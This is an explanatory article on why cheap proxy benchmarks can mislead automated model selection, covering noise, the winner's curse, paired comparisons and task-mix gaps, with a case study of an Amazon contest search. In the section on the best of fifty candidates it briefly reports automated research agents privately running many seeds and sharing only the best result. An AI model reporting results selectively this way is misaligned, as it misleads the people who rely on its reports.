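# When a cheap proxy benchmark misleads automated model selection, and how to detect it

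## How automated model selection uses a cheap benchmark

In automated model selection, a program rather than a researcher tries many versions of a machine-learning model and decides which to keep. The benchmark that the model's owners care about is usually too slow or too expensive to run on every version, so the program scores most of them on a cheaper substitute. Sometimes the two benchmarks give very different results. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He et al., 2026) describes a search at Amazon whose internal score climbed to a record 0.93–0.94, while the score it was meant to raise, on the public leaderboard of an NVIDIA reasoning contest, stayed between 0.84 and 0.85.

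A proxy benchmark, or proxy, takes fewer resources to run than the full benchmark it stands in for. A gain on the proxy carries over when the full benchmark also shows a gain. How the search uses the proxy score helps explain why gains sometimes fail to carry over.

### The selection loop

The best-known recent example is the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026), a small open-source project in which an AI coding agent experiments overnight on the training of a small language model. The project has three files that matter. One contains the data preparation and the evaluation code, and the agent may not touch it. Another contains the model, the optimiser and the training loop, and there the agent may change anything it likes. The last is a page of plain-text instructions that a human writes. The agent then repeats the following steps:

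1. It edits the training file, for instance by changing the learning rate or the number of layers.
2. It trains a model for exactly five minutes.
3. It runs the fixed evaluation code, which measures validation bits per byte: roughly, how many bits the model needs to encode each byte of text held back from training. Lower is better, and the measure does not depend on the size of the model's vocabulary, so quite different designs are comparable.
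4. If the number has fallen, it keeps the edit. Otherwise it goes back to the previous version.
5. It starts again from whatever it kept.

Karpathy's launch post, which Garry's List reproduced in *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, describes the agent accumulating commits (saved versions of the code) as it finds settings with lower loss. Each run lasts five minutes, whatever the agent changed, which allows about twelve experiments an hour, or a hundred in a night. The search therefore looks for the best model that one particular machine can train in five minutes, which may not be the best model after five hours.

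A candidate is a version that the search proposes and scores. Depending on the search, it may be a model, a checkpoint saved partway through training, a training recipe or a program. The incumbent is the candidate currently kept, which the next one is compared against; *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) calls it the "current champion". The keep filter is the rule that decides whether a candidate replaces the incumbent. In *autoresearch*, the filter keeps a change if the metric improved. One drawback of this simple rule is that the search is greedy and never accepts a worse candidate that could lead to a better one later.

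The running best is the highest-performing candidate so far and its score. Under the *autoresearch* rule, this candidate is always the incumbent, because any candidate with a better score replaces the incumbent. The two can differ when the filter requires more than a better score, such as a second evaluation.

Most candidates fail. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a loop of this kind on three small training tasks and logged 1,197 candidates. The filter kept 45. Another 592 ran properly but did not improve on the incumbent, and the rest crashed, ran over budget or broke one of the task's limits. A plot of the running best over such a search has long flat stretches and an occasional step. Because the running best can never get worse, the plot looks reassuring whether or not the steps are real improvements.

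Karpathy's own headline run had similar proportions. Over two days the agent tried about 700 changes and found 20 that helped. Afterwards he wrote on X that any metric that is "reasonably efficient to evaluate" can be "autoresearched by an agent swarm" (Kahn 2026, *‘The Karpathy Loop’*). In a parenthesis he extended the claim to metrics that are less efficient to evaluate but have a more efficient proxy, such as training a smaller network. This extension greatly widens the range of problems open to this kind of search, but unlike the original claim, it assumes that changes that improve the proxy also improve what it stands for.

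### What it would cost to use the full benchmark every time

Scoring every candidate on the full benchmark would avoid the assumption, but it takes far more money and time. Eight H100s, NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, together rent for about $24 an hour. On that hardware, a five-minute test run of a 12-layer model in Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025), the larger codebase from which *autoresearch* descends, costs about $2. A run long enough to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, takes about two hours and costs about $48. Seven hundred test runs would therefore cost about $1,400 and take a little over two days, while seven hundred of the longer runs would cost nearly $34,000 and take about 58 days.

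GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and its benchmark costs little to run. Evaluations in which a model works as an agent, taking many steps on each task, cost far more. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) lists the cost of a single pass through several of them. The table compares some of these costs with those of the *nanochat* runs and multiplies each by 700, the number of candidates in Karpathy's search.

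| What one candidate goes through | Cost for one candidate | Cost for 700 |
|---|---|---|
| *nanochat*, five-minute run, 12 layers | about $2 | about $1,400 |
| *nanochat*, run to GPT-2 level | about $48 | about $34,000 |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks), costliest setup | $2,829 | about $2.0 million |
| MLE-bench (75 machine-learning contests), one attempt each | about $5,500 | about $3.9 million |
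| PaperBench (replicating 20 research papers) | about $9,500 | about $6.7 million |

These are spring 2026 prices, and the agent figures depend heavily on the model. The cheapest setup on GAIA cost $7.80. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026) gives a more typical figure: running 9 models on 9 benchmarks cost about $40,000, an average of roughly $500 per model per benchmark. At that rate, testing several hundred candidates on one benchmark would still cost more than $100,000. A single run is also a noisy measurement, and repeating runs adds to the cost. Hugging Face estimates that running PaperBench eight times for one agent costs more than $75,000.

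Time can be a tighter limit than money. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) covers twelve weeks of automated search in Amazon's book recommendations, where one system needed 9 to 19 hours per iteration. Testing candidates one at a time without a break, that system could get through about 100 to 225 in twelve weeks, which *autoresearch* can do in a night or two.

Nearly every sizeable model search uses a proxy benchmark, so the practical choice is how good a proxy to use. Baskaran, Hebbar and colleagues write in *Adaptive Proxy Evaluation for Autonomously Improving ML Agents* that a weak proxy promotes candidates that look good early and fail later, while a strong one takes too much compute to run at scale.

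### Four kinds of proxy

The simplest proxy is a subset of the full benchmark's own tasks. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) gave AI agents ten hours on one GPU to improve a small language model on a chosen benchmark. The paper prints the log of one agent working on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. The agent first used 20 problems to test the starting model, which scored zero. It then tested its trained versions on 150 problems, where they scored 28.7% and then 37.3%. Twenty problems were enough to show that the starting model could not do the task, but they would have been too few to choose reliably between two similar models, because each problem is worth five percentage points.

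When cutting the number of tasks doesn't save enough money, switching to a different, easier set of tasks can. In PaperBench's Code-Dev variant, the agent writes the code for replicating a paper, but nobody runs it. Hugging Face estimates that an evaluation on this variant costs about $4,200, less than half the price of the original. The variant doesn't test whether the code works, which is a large omission for someone who wants replicated results.

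Another option is to keep the same tasks but use a smaller model or a shorter training run. For example, the agent tested Karpathy's 700 changes on a 12-layer model, and he then applied the 20 surviving changes together to a 24-layer one. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the time needed to reach GPT-2's level fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, about 11%. The proxy worked in this case, though the increase in model size was modest. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, warns in a note on a similar small-scale contest that training a model of 124 million parameters probably looks very different from what matters above 100 billion. However, it also notes that Muon, an optimiser invented for that contest, was later used in the far larger models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. METR expects that ideas whose benefit grows with scale can transfer to larger models,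 but that tricks specific to small models mostly will not.

Finally, a search may use a proxy because the real test answers are hidden. Contest organisers and benchmark designers withhold them, so the people running the search have to build their own version of the test from public data, and a bigger budget would not give them access to the real one. In *AutoRSE* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents improve recommender systems, the agents compare their experiments on public validation data, and the rules forbid using the hidden test labels or feedback from the official checker. The internal score in the Amazon search was also a proxy of this kind.

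In practice, one proxy can combine several of these kinds. For people who want to run *autoresearch* on a laptop, Karpathy recommends switching to TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, measuring validation loss on much less text, and cutting the model from eight layers to perhaps four. Together, these changes make the task easier, the sample smaller and the model smaller, so if a gain then fails to show up on the original setup, any of them could be responsible.

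### What has to carry over

The claim that a proxy "tracks" the full benchmark can mean at least three things, and it can be true in one sense but false in another. In what follows, *P*(*x*) is the proxy score of candidate *x* and *F*(*x*) is its full benchmark score, and higher is better for both.

- The level carries over if *P*(*x*) is close to *F*(*x*). A candidate with 80% on the proxy gets about 80% on the full benchmark.
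- The ranking carries over if sorting a group of candidates by *P* gives the same order as sorting them by *F*.
- The direction of a change carries over if, when an edit turns the incumbent *x* into *x*′, the differences *P*(*x*′) − *P*(*x*) and *F*(*x*′) − *F*(*x*) have the same sign.

Model selection depends on the ranking of candidates and the direction of the differences between them, and can usually tolerate errors in the absolute scores. Suppose three candidates score 70, 75 and 80 on the proxy and 40, 44 and 47 on the full benchmark. The proxy scores are about 30 points too high, so publishing them would mislead readers, but the search still picks the best candidate. Now suppose the full scores are 70, 79 and 76. Every proxy score is within four points of the full score, but the search picks the wrong candidate. Because the search compares candidates with each other, proxy errors can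 change its choice only if they differ from one candidate to the next.

An exception arises when the keep filter includes a fixed threshold. One task in Ning and colleagues' experiments rewards faster training of an image classifier, as long as its accuracy is at least 96%. If a proxy overestimated that accuracy by one point, the filter would keep candidates that fail the real requirement, however well the proxy ranked them.

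Judging the direction of a change means ranking two candidates, but it deserves separate treatment because the candidates are so alike. Hugging Face describes research on HELM, a large suite of language-model tests, in which the researchers cut the computation by a factor of 100 to 200 and the order of the models barely changed. That is good evidence about ranking models from different developers, which tend to differ a lot, but a search mostly compares the current best candidate with a copy that has one edit. In the longest run by Ning and colleagues, 36 kept changes together lowered the loss by 0.81%, an average of around 0.02% each. A proxy that ranks a whole leaderboard correctly could still be nearly useless for judging changes that small.

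This also applies to Karpathy's 11%, because he tested the 20 changes on the larger model together. The improvement could mean that all 20 carried over, or that most of them did while the rest did nothing or did slight harm. *nanochat* is stricter about contributions to its code, which have to work at every model depth.

There are four main reasons a candidate can set a record on the proxy but not on the full benchmark. Noise is the first to rule out, because divergence, strictly defined, includes only disagreements about which candidate is better that are too large for noise to explain. More than one cause can affect the same search, and each needs a different remedy. For example, repeating an evaluation averages out noise but doesn't fix a proxy that tests the wrong skill.

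- Noise. Scores vary from run to run for reasons unrelated to quality, and a search that keeps the highest of many scores will tend to keep lucky ones.
- Different tasks. The proxy measures abilities that overlap only partly with those the full benchmark measures, so a candidate can improve on one and not on the other.
- Small subsets. A handful of tasks from the full benchmark may represent the rest poorly, especially for a candidate unlike the models on which someone chose the subset.
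- Repeated optimisation. Hundreds of rounds of selection on the same proxy favour whatever raises its score, including quirks of the proxy that have nothing to do with the full benchmark.

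## Why the highest of many noisy scores is too high

A benchmark score is an estimate that can change if someone reruns the model or swaps the benchmark's hundred tasks for another hundred of the same kind. When a search keeps the highest of many scores, the error in that score can easily be larger than the real differences between the candidates.

### Where the noise comes from

One source of noise is the choice of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger pool. A model scores above its real ability when the draw happens to favor questions it is good at. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives an example with no other randomness. Out of 100 true-or-false questions, model A always gets 50 right and model B always gets 52. B is still not reliably better, because the number of questions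 A can answer would vary from one draw to the next with a standard deviation of 5.

Another source of noise is randomness in the model's own answers. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points for nine models, each run with 20 random seeds on small mathematics benchmarks. The top of that range is hard to believe, since independent answers to the 30 problems of AIME, a mathematics contest, can't produce a standard deviation above about 9 points. The lower end fits the results in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), where the standard deviation on 30 AIME problems was 0.7 to 1.2 points when each score averaged 32 answers per problem. For single answers it would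 be √32 times as large, or 4 to 7 points.

The training seed also adds noise to the scores. It fixes the random choices made in training, such as the order of the data, so two runs of one recipe with different seeds produce different models. How much they differ varies a lot between projects. In a test described in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), changing only the seed moved scores by roughly twice the ±3.4 points of sampling error expected from a benchmark of 1,000 items. In the *Consensus* experiments, three independent training runs varied by only 0.3 points. Measuring this noise requires training the same model several times, which is often too expensive, so *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes using the scatter of scores over the last few checkpoints of a single run instead.

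Repeating an evaluation only reveals noise from whatever changes between runs. For *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that interpret images and video, the researchers ran one model three times with different seeds, and the standard deviation was below half a point on all five tasks they measured. They warn against using that figure to compare models, because all three runs used the same items and the choice of items is the largest source of uncertainty.

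### The error in one score

For tasks that a model either passes or fails, with one attempt at each, the standard error of the pass rate is

SE = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

where *p* is the true pass rate and *n* the number of tasks. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one. With 100 tasks and a true pass rate of 40%, it is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100) = 0.049, or 4.9 points, so about a third of all measurements will fall outside the range from 35% to 45%. Halving the error takes four times as many tasks.

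The formula covers both the luck of the task draw and the luck of the answers, but not the training seed. Miller separates the two parts it does cover:

Var(score) = ( Var(*x*) + E[*σ*²] ) / *n*

Here *x* is the model's chance of solving a given task, so Var(*x*) reflects how much the tasks differ in difficulty, and E[*σ*²] is the average randomness of the answers to one task. If the chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Var(*x*) is 1/12 and E[*σ*²] is 1/6. Answering every task several times and averaging shrinks only E[*σ*²], so six attempts per task would cut the total variance by 5/9, and no number of attempts could cut it by more than 2/3. Turning off the randomness in the model's answers is not equivalent, because it can increase Var(*x*). In one of Miller's examples, it triples Var(*x*) because every task becomes a certain pass or a certain fail.

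The formula also treats the tasks as independent, but if several questions concern one passage, a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the one this formula gives.

The usual error bars are also too narrow for small proxies. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many benchmarks with known true pass rates and found that the usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 tasks. The interval is less reliable with fewer tasks, and it breaks down when the score is near 0% or 100%. In the *PostTrainBench* log, the agent tested its starting model on 20 programming problems and the model failed them all, which gives a standard error of zero, as if the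 result were certain. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 0% to about 16% for this result.

### The best of fifty equal candidates

Suppose a search scores 50 candidates on 100 tasks each, all 50 have a true pass rate of exactly 40%, and their errors are independent. Each score is an unbiased estimate, but the highest score is biased upward because a candidate can only come first by having a large positive error. The expected maximum of 50 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.25, and each score has a standard error of about 4.9 points. The winner's score will therefore be about 2.25 × 4.9 ≈ 11 points too high on average, or about 51%.

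The table gives the same calculation for other sizes of search. Seven hundred is the number of changes in Karpathy's run.

| Equally good candidates | Expected maximum, in standard errors | Overstatement with 100 tasks | Overstatement with 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 4.1 points | 2.1 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.5 points | 3.8 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11.0 points | 5.5 points |
| 700 | 3.14 | 15.4 points | 7.7 points |

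Most of the damage comes early. Going from one candidate to ten adds 7.5 points, and going from 50 to 700 adds only about 4 more. (A common shortcut for the expected maximum, √(2 ln *K*) for *K* candidates, is too high at these sizes. It gives 2.80 for 50.)

Running a method with several training seeds can add candidates that go uncounted. Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, lists a case in which automated research agents privately ran many seeds of one method and shared only the best result. Ten seeds of one method are close to ten candidates of equal quality, so the highest of their scores will overstate the method's quality in the same way.

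The 11-point figure is an upper figure for this example because it assumes independent errors. In practice, a search usually runs all its candidates on the same 100 tasks, and if those tasks happen to be easy, every score goes up together. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) includes this shared error in its model of the selection step. The shared error doesn't affect which candidate wins, and it averages out to zero on fresh tasks, so only the part of the error that differs between candidates inflates the winner's score. If the correlation between the candidates' results is 0.5, that part has a standard deviation of 4.9 × √0.5 ≈ 3.5 points, and the best of 50 scores is 7.8 points too high instead of 11.

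### When some candidates really are better

Real candidates differ in quality, so a high score is some evidence of a good candidate. The larger these differences are relative to the noise, the more of the top candidate's lead is likely to be real.

Let *q* be a candidate's true quality, measured from the average of all candidates, and let *s* = *q* + *e* be its score, where *e* is noise unrelated to *q*. If *q* has variance *τ*² and *e* has variance *σ*², the scores have variance *τ*² + *σ*², and the covariance of *q* with *s* is *τ*². The best linear prediction of *q* from *s* multiplies *s* by the covariance divided by the variance of *s*:

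E[*q* | *s*] = *s* × *τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²)

The fraction on the right is the shrinkage factor, the true variance divided by the total variance. When both distributions are normal, the prediction is exactly the expected quality.

Suppose true quality varies with a standard deviation of 3 points and the noise is 4.9 points, as before. The total variance is 9 + 24 = 33, so the scores have a standard deviation of about 5.7, and the best of 50 will be 2.25 × 5.7 ≈ 12.9 points above the average. The shrinkage factor is 9/33, or 0.27, so the winner's true quality is only about 3.5 points above the average. If the average candidate solves 40% of the tasks, the top score will be nearly 53%, but the candidate that earned it can solve only about 43.5%.

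Selection still helped here, since a random pick would have gained nothing on average, while selecting on true quality would have gained 6.7 points. With 400 tasks instead of 100, the noise variance falls from 24 to 6. The top scorer of 50 then scores only 8.7 points above the average, but its true quality is 5.2 points above it, so a better proxy can yield a better model even though the top score is lower.

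Noise alone can make a worse candidate appear to beat the incumbent. In a mature search, most edits do harm. When Hu and Tang had language models rewrite their own instructions, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites after the first round improved on the incumbent. Suppose the 50 candidates are on average 5 points worse than an incumbent whose quality is known. By the same arithmetic, the highest-scoring candidate appears 7.9 points better than the incumbent but is actually 1.5 points worse.

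The shrinkage factor depends on *τ*², which a search can estimate by subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the observed scores. This estimate is rough when the task set is small. In Hu and Tang's experiments with 16 tasks, estimates of a similar factor from single runs had a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.21, on a scale from 0 to 1. The normal model also made the scores look more reliable than they were, because a few catastrophically bad rewrites inflated the apparent spread in quality.

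If every candidate's score is equally noisy, shrinking the scores changes the winner's estimated true rate but not which candidate wins. The winner can change when some candidates were tested on more tasks than others. With the same average and spread as above, a candidate that scores 55% on 20 tasks has an expected true rate of about 41%, while one that scores 50% on 400 tasks has an expected true rate of 46%.

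### The curse and its size in practice

This effect is commonly called the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. The first name is older and comes from auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be whoever most overestimated the prize's value. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, described the same problem in decision analysis: someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. Their remedy is to shrink the estimates by Bayesian methods, as the formula above does in the simplest case. A blog post, also called *The optimizer's curse* (2026), adds that the choice may be good even though it is a mistake to believe its estimated value.

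The curse weakens as the options' true values move apart. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected most of their figures for the expected disappointment with three options after a reader found an error in the simulation. In units of the noise's standard deviation, the corrected disappointment is 0.85 when the options are equally good, 0.54 when neighbouring options are one unit apart, and 0.21 when they are two units apart. The original paper gave 0.22 and 0.05 for the last two, which greatly overstated how quickly the curse weakens.

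Public leaderboards show a modest version of the effect. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 of them. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-engineering tasks, two of the 173 entries tied for first at 79.2%. To estimate how much of that score was luck, the study repeatedly ranked all the entries on a smaller random sample of the tasks and measured how far each sample's winner exceeded its own score on the full set. After rescaling, the overstatement was 0.9 points. It would be about 5 points if all 173 entries were equally good and their errors were independent, but real entries differ in quality and tend to succeed on the same tasks. Even so, 7 of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points. The largest overstatements, 3.1 and 3.9 points, were on two benchmarks with only 50 tasks each.

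A search will often overstate its best score more than a leaderboard does, because its task sets are smaller and its candidates closer together. Hu and Tang measured the effect in loops where small Qwen models proposed four rewrites of an instruction at a time and kept the best one if it beat the incumbent. They scored the kept rewrites again on 600 tasks that the loop never used. For 72 rewrites kept in the first round, when no earlier decision had used the selection tasks, the gain on the selection tasks exceeded the gain on the 600 unused tasks by an average of 9.1 points with 16 selection tasks, 3.2 with 64 and 0.1 with 256. Their noise model had predicted 9.0, 3.8 and 1.3. The averages agree closely partly because errors of several points in individual settings happened to cancel. On one dataset with 16 selection tasks, the model predicted an overstatement of 7.0 points, but the measured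 one was 12.9.

### Comparing two candidates on the same tasks

When a search compares a candidate with the incumbent, it needs the error of the difference between their scores. If the two ran on separate sets of tasks, the variances add, and two candidates near 40% on 100 tasks each have a difference with a standard error of 6.9 points. If both ran on the same tasks, the search can compare them task by task. This paired comparison has the standard error

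SE(*A* − *B*) = √( SE(*A*)² + SE(*B*)² − 2 *r* SE(*A*) SE(*B*) )

where *r* is the correlation between their results across tasks. Models tend to find the same tasks hard, so *r* is usually positive, and the last term removes the variation in difficulty that both have faced. With *r* = 0.5 the 6.9 points fall to 4.9, and with *r* = 0.8 they fall to 3.1. Wang compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that on many benchmarks the paired error of a difference is about as large as the ordinary error of one score, which is what *r* = 0.5 gives. Miller calls the reduction "free", since it requires no extra evaluation.

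When two candidates attempt the same pass-or-fail tasks, only the tasks on which they disagree contribute to the difference between their scores. The *PostTrainBench* agent's later model solved 56 of 150 problems and its earlier one 43, a difference of 8.7 points. If the scores are treated as separate samples, the standard error of the difference is 5.4 points, so the difference is 1.6 standard errors and could easily be luck. Suppose the later model solved 25 problems that the earlier one failed, and failed 12 that the earlier one solved. The paired standard error is then 4.0 points and the difference is 2.2 standard errors, just above the usual threshold of 1.96.

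Pairing works best when combined with repeated answers. On HumanEval's full 164 problems, Wang puts the smallest significant difference at 11 points for an unpaired comparison of models near 50%. Pairing or averaging over many answers lowers it to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4, because pairing removes most of the variation between tasks and averaging removes most of the randomness in the answers. Closely related models gain even more. For two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, the error from the choice of tasks on SWE-bench Verified was only about a sixth of the error from randomness in the answers. The same is probably true of candidates one edit apart, which makes extra answers per task a good use of a search's budget.

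A paired comparison still doesn't account for variation from the training seed. It tests whether one trained model beats another, but the purpose of a search over recipes is to find the better recipe, and a model can win because of a lucky seed even if its recipe is no better. Wang tested pairs of models that differed only in their seed. On one question-answering benchmark, more pairs differed significantly than expected by chance, and on another, fewer did. If a search trains each recipe only once, its results can't show which of these cases applies.

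Pairing does not remove the effect of selection either. If 50 candidates are all exactly as good as the incumbent, with equal and independent errors, the chance that at least one beats it by more than 1.96 standard errors is about 31%, compared with 2.5% for a single candidate chosen in advance. In a long search, such chance wins produce false keeps, which are candidates that replace the incumbent without being better.

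The standard error of a paired difference applies only to tasks like those in the proxy. A difference of 5 points with a standard error of 1 is strong evidence that the candidate is better at such tasks. If the full benchmark contains other kinds of tasks, the small standard error gives no information about how the candidate will do on them.

### Measuring the record again

If noise has inflated the highest score in a search, that score should fall when the winner is tested again. In the example with real differences, the winner's score should fall from nearly 53% to about 43.5% on average on 100 fresh tasks. Xu and colleagues ran this kind of test on their leaderboards by ranking the models on a random half of the tasks and then scoring them on the other half. Over many splits, the average gap between the leader's two scores was 2.4 points.

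To check whether a high score was lucky, a repeat measurement has to vary the source of the luck. Running the model again on the same tasks only resamples its answers. Using new tasks also tests whether the original tasks happened to favor the model, and retraining with a new seed tests whether the original seed did. A single repeat on 100 tasks has an error of 4.9 points, so one lower score doesn't show that the whole gain was luck.

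Suppose the winning candidate scores 53% again on fresh tasks from the same pool, and so does a rerun of its recipe with a new seed, but the full benchmark still shows no gain even though it is precise enough to detect one. Noise can't explain this. The candidate is better at what the proxy tests, perhaps because the search found a fault in the proxy to exploit, or because the proxy and the full benchmark test different things.

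## When the proxy contains different tasks from the full benchmark

A proxy that contains different tasks from the full benchmark can mislead a search even if every score on it is exact. If ciphers make up half of the proxy and a tenth of the full benchmark, the search will favour candidates that improve at ciphers, including some that have become worse at everything else. When the tasks fall into types, the size of this error is simple to calculate.

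### How the mix of tasks creates a gap

Let *w*ₖ be the share of the proxy's tasks that belong to type *k*, and let *v*ₖ be the same type's share of the full benchmark. A benchmark score is an average over tasks, so it equals the score on each type multiplied by that type's share, added up over the types. Suppose an edit to the incumbent changes the score on type *k* by *p*ₖ on the proxy's tasks and by *f*ₖ on the full benchmark's tasks. The overall changes are

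Δ*P* = Σ *w*ₖ *p*ₖ  and  Δ*F* = Σ *v*ₖ *f*ₖ

Subtracting the first from the second, and adding and subtracting Σ *v*ₖ *p*ₖ along the way, gives

Δ*F* − Δ*P* = Σ (*v*ₖ − *w*ₖ) *p*ₖ + Σ *v*ₖ (*f*ₖ − *p*ₖ)

The first sum is the part of the gap that comes from the different shares. The second is the remainder, which comes from differences within a type. It matters if, for example, both benchmarks contain equation puzzles but the full benchmark's are longer, and the edit helps only with short ones.

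This invented example has three types of task. The changes within each type are the same on both benchmarks, so the remainder is zero.

| Task type | Share of proxy | Share of full benchmark | Change in score | Effect on proxy | Effect on full benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.2 | 0.5 | −4 | −0.8 | −2.0 |
| Arithmetic | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ciphers | 0.5 | 0.1 | +10 | +5.0 | +1.0 |
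| Total | 1 | 1 | | +4.2 | −1.0 |

The proxy score rises by 4.2 points, while the full benchmark score falls by 1.0. Ciphers account for 4.0 points of the 5.2-point gap and logic for the other 1.2. Adding proxy tasks in the same proportions would not shrink the gap.

Both sets of shares add up to 1, so an edit that improves every task type equally creates no gap, however much the shares differ. The first sum can't be larger than ½ Σ |*v*ₖ − *w*ₖ| times the difference between the largest and smallest change. In the example, that limit is 0.4 × 14 = 5.6 points. A proxy with the wrong mix is therefore fairly safe for judging edits that improve all task types by similar amounts, but much riskier for edits aimed at one type, such as adding cipher problems to the training data.

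A search that records the proxy score for each task type can weight the changes by the full benchmark's shares instead, which gives the correct −1.0 in the example. This removes only the first sum, and it requires knowing the full benchmark's shares and having enough proxy tasks of every type to measure each change.

### The Amazon campaign, round by round

The Amazon search whose internal score reached 0.93–0.94 looks like a case of this. Shi and colleagues entered it in a contest where everyone fine-tuned the same 30-billion-parameter NVIDIA model to solve puzzles by working out a hidden rule. One participant's plan, *Kaggle NVIDIA Nemotron Reasoning Challenge*, lists six types of puzzle in the contest's training data, including ciphers, unit conversions and bit-string operations.

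The campaign ran for four rounds over several weeks. In each round, eight AI agents started from the same fixed training code. One reran the baseline, and the other seven each tried a change to the data or the training settings. Another agent then collected the results and looked up the public leaderboard. A final agent rewrote the search policy, the instructions for the next round.

| Round | What the search mainly did | Internal score | Leaderboard score |
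|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ran the starting recipe | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | Improved basic training settings | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | Combined the early improvements | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | Worked on the weakest type of puzzle | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | Rebalanced the types of puzzle | 0.89 | 0.86 |

For the first two rounds, the internal score was an excellent guide to the leaderboard score. The model was weakest on equation puzzles, where its internal score had been stuck at about 0.65. In round 3, some candidates raised this to up to 0.82, and the overall internal score reached its record, but the leaderboard score barely changed. The system then tried the opposite, giving equation puzzles less weight. The internal score on equations fell, but the leaderboard score did not get worse.

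After these results, the policy for round 4 changed from raising the internal score to trying changes that might lower it but raise the leaderboard score, such as rebalancing overrepresented types of puzzle and choosing checkpoints by a reweighted average. The best result of round 4 fell short of the internal record but had the campaign's highest leaderboard score, 0.86. On 1 June 2026, that put it 8th among roughly 4,000 entries, one point behind the leader.

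### Does the mix of tasks explain it?

Shi and colleagues conclude that equation puzzles were no longer what limited the model's real performance. This explanation is plausible, and it would follow from the formula above if equations were common in the internal test and rare on the leaderboard. The paper doesn't report those shares, though, so it's unclear how much of the internal gain came from equations. The score on equations rose by 0.17. For that alone to raise the overall internal score by 0.09, equations would have to make up more than half of the internal test. If they made up one sixth, they would account for less than 0.03, and most of the gain would have come from other types of puzzle.

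The probes with more and less weight on equations are also weaker evidence than they appear. If equations made up one sixth of the leaderboard's puzzles too, and the whole improvement carried over, the leaderboard score would have risen by less than 3 points. NVIDIA's *Lessons From the Leaderboard*, a July 2026 review of the contest, mentions a participant's warning that resubmitting the same entry could move its score by a few points. The leaderboard scores are also rounded to 0.01, so a reported rise from 0.84 to 0.85 could be anything from almost nothing to almost two points. This noise could easily have hidden a real effect from the equation puzzles.

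Another possibility is that the candidates became better at the internal test's equation puzzles but not at the hidden ones, an effect that the remainder in the formula represents. Both probes fit this explanation too, since losing an ability that never helped on the leaderboard would do no harm there. The paper's description of the system's design also supports it, because Shi and colleagues write that the feedback comes from the "same distribution" as the objective. If that was true of the internal test, both tests had the same mix of tasks, and the most likely cause of such a large gap is that the search overfitted the internal test. But the paper also describes round 4 as rebalancing overrepresented types, which suggests that the mixes differed.

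Leaderboard scores for each type of puzzle would help settle this. The contest's leaderboard gave only a single number. But according to NVIDIA's review, one competitor used "per-domain public checks" to see which changes helped which puzzles, so some information of this kind was available.

The divergence in round 3 is unlikely to be noise. If all of the internal gain had carried over, the leaderboard score would have been about 0.93, six points above the best human entry. It is much less certain that the new policy worked, because the only evidence is a single increase from 0.85 to 0.86. The agents also checked the leaderboard after every round and had instructions to treat it as authoritative, so the 0.86 is partly a product of selection, although four rounds probably inflated it only slightly.

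The contest's final ranking used a separate private leaderboard. NVIDIA's review discusses the three winning entries and doesn't mention the Amazon system, so that system's 8th place is only a provisional rank from the public leaderboard. The competitor who ran the checks by type fell from second on the public leaderboard to sixth on the private one. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their account of the reversal rests on one unreplicated campaign with one base model and one benchmark.

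### Why an easier proxy can be a better one

Proxies also differ from full benchmarks in difficulty, sometimes deliberately. *Terminal-Bench* 2.0 consists of 89 hard tasks that an AI agent must complete by typing commands into a terminal. Newer versions exist, including the one in Marten's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, but the results below are for 2.0 and its revision 2.1. The best models solved less than 65% of the 2.0 tasks when it came out, and small models solve almost none. Qwen 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, scores below 1%, or less than one task per full run.

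Scores this close to zero can't show whether a change is useful, a problem called a floor effect. Suppose a change to the training doubles a model's odds of solving every task. A model that solved 1% of 89 tasks will now solve 2%, a gain of one point on a score with a standard error of about one point. On 100 easier tasks, where the same model solved 30%, doubling the odds takes it to 46%, a gain of 16 points on a score with a standard error of 4.6. Relative to the standard error, the same improvement produces a gain nearly four times as large on the easier tasks.

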